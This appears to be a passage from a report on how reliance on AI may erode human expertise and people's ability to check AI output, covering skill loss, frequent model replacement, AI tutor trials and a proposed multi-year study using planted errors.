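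AI could weaken these conditions in two ways. Experts usually learn by doing the easier parts of a job as beginners, and AI often takes over those parts first. If careers last 40 years and newcomers stop learning a skill, about a quarter of the people who have it will retire within ten years and half within twenty. The profession would seem fully staffed for most of that time. AI could also cause many people to make the same mistake. Two doctors who misread different scans can correct each other, but if both rely on one model, they may both accept its error.

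Some work is easier to check than to do. A diner can tell that a meal is bad without knowing how to cook, and a computer can check a formal proof. A medical diagnosis or a summary of legal evidence is much harder to judge without the skill that produced it. So the evidence from individuals is a reason for concern about particular professions, but it doesn't show that humanity as a whole is losing control. That depends more on whether enough independent people can still check the work than on how many can do it.

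### When the model keeps changing

With each new model, people have to relearn what mistakes to expect, and this takes longer as models improve because errors become rarer.

Suppose someone asks an AI 20 questions every working day and needs to see ten errors to recognize the pattern. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, that takes a week. If its successor is wrong 1% of the time, it takes ten weeks, even if the person notices every error. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after less than eleven weeks, so a careful user could learn when to doubt a model just as the company replaced it.

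People who use a better model may stop expecting errors and miss the few that remain, which may be the most convincing ones. They would still make fewer mistakes overall than with the worse model, so this is no reason to keep the worse one. Most experiments used a single model in one or a few sessions, so they can't show how people adjust to a new one.

*Who's in Charge?* reports that potential disempowerment became more common in ratings data from late 2024 to late 2025, especially after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025. The researchers do not know why. The rise took several months, while a change caused only by the new models would probably have happened at once. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings.

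### Designs that keep people practicing

In the Turkish experiment, giving students hints instead of answers largely prevented the harm, but it did not make them better at mathematics than ordinary practice did. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper on human and machine thinking, describes a recent trial of another approach with 704 learners. People who received feedback on how they had used an AI assistant asked it for answers less often and later did better without it. Rewarding people for using less help had neither effect. Feedback may work because it makes people aware of a habit they hadn't noticed, whereas someone who only wants the reward can skip help they need.

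Even a well-designed AI tool helps only if people use it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomized trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor set up to coach students rather than give answers, at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The program raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, a small gain that is about the same as practice software achieves without AI. Nearly every student tried the tutor, but the median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days. Even in sessions where students made mistakes, they usually didn't ask it for help. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes another study, in which students who worked on their own after school averaged about two minutes a week on a tutoring platform. Adding a human tutor raised the average only to three minutes.

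People may also lose interest in a tutor that holds back answers. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* cites a small study in which people learned less from a chatbot that responded with questions than from one that gave answers, because most people using the first one lost interest. A design that preserves skill in an experiment may therefore fail once people can switch to an assistant that gives them the answer. Schools can set aside class time for practice without AI. Employers could also set aside time for this, but they would have to pay for slower work now to keep skills they might need later.

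### What a long-term study would need

No randomized trial has yet followed people's abilities over the years in which those abilities normally develop. The closest study described in *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a paper on how people learn to check claims, had people judge claims with AI for a month. Their accuracy without AI fell over the four weeks, but the study had no comparison group, so harder claims or boredom may explain the drop. As a better measure, the paper proposes testing how well people judge new claims on topics they have not practiced, months later and without AI, with the option of saying that the evidence is insufficient.

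A trial could follow newly hired programmers or trainee doctors for three years. Workplaces would be randomly assigned to give them unrestricted AI, AI that gives hints first, or unrestricted AI except on one day a week, when they would work without it. A comparison group with no AI would be ideal but hard to maintain. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a clearer warning.

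Every six months, the trainees would do some work without AI and then review AI work that contained planted errors. Comparing the results would distinguish people who can no longer do a task from people who can't check one. A separate test could measure automation bias by giving them wrong advice along with the evidence against it. Doctors could take these tests on recorded examinations, so no patient would be at risk. Half the workplaces in each group could keep the same model throughout while the other half received each new one, which would show how much frequent updates add to the problem.

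The trial would need about 1,250 examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in doctors' detection rate from 30% to 25%, and more in practice because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results. At the end, everyone would work without AI for two months. If those who had fallen behind caught up within weeks, organizations could manage the risk with occasional practice. If they did not catch up, and also missed the planted errors, employers would have to rebuild their skills before relying on them to check AI.
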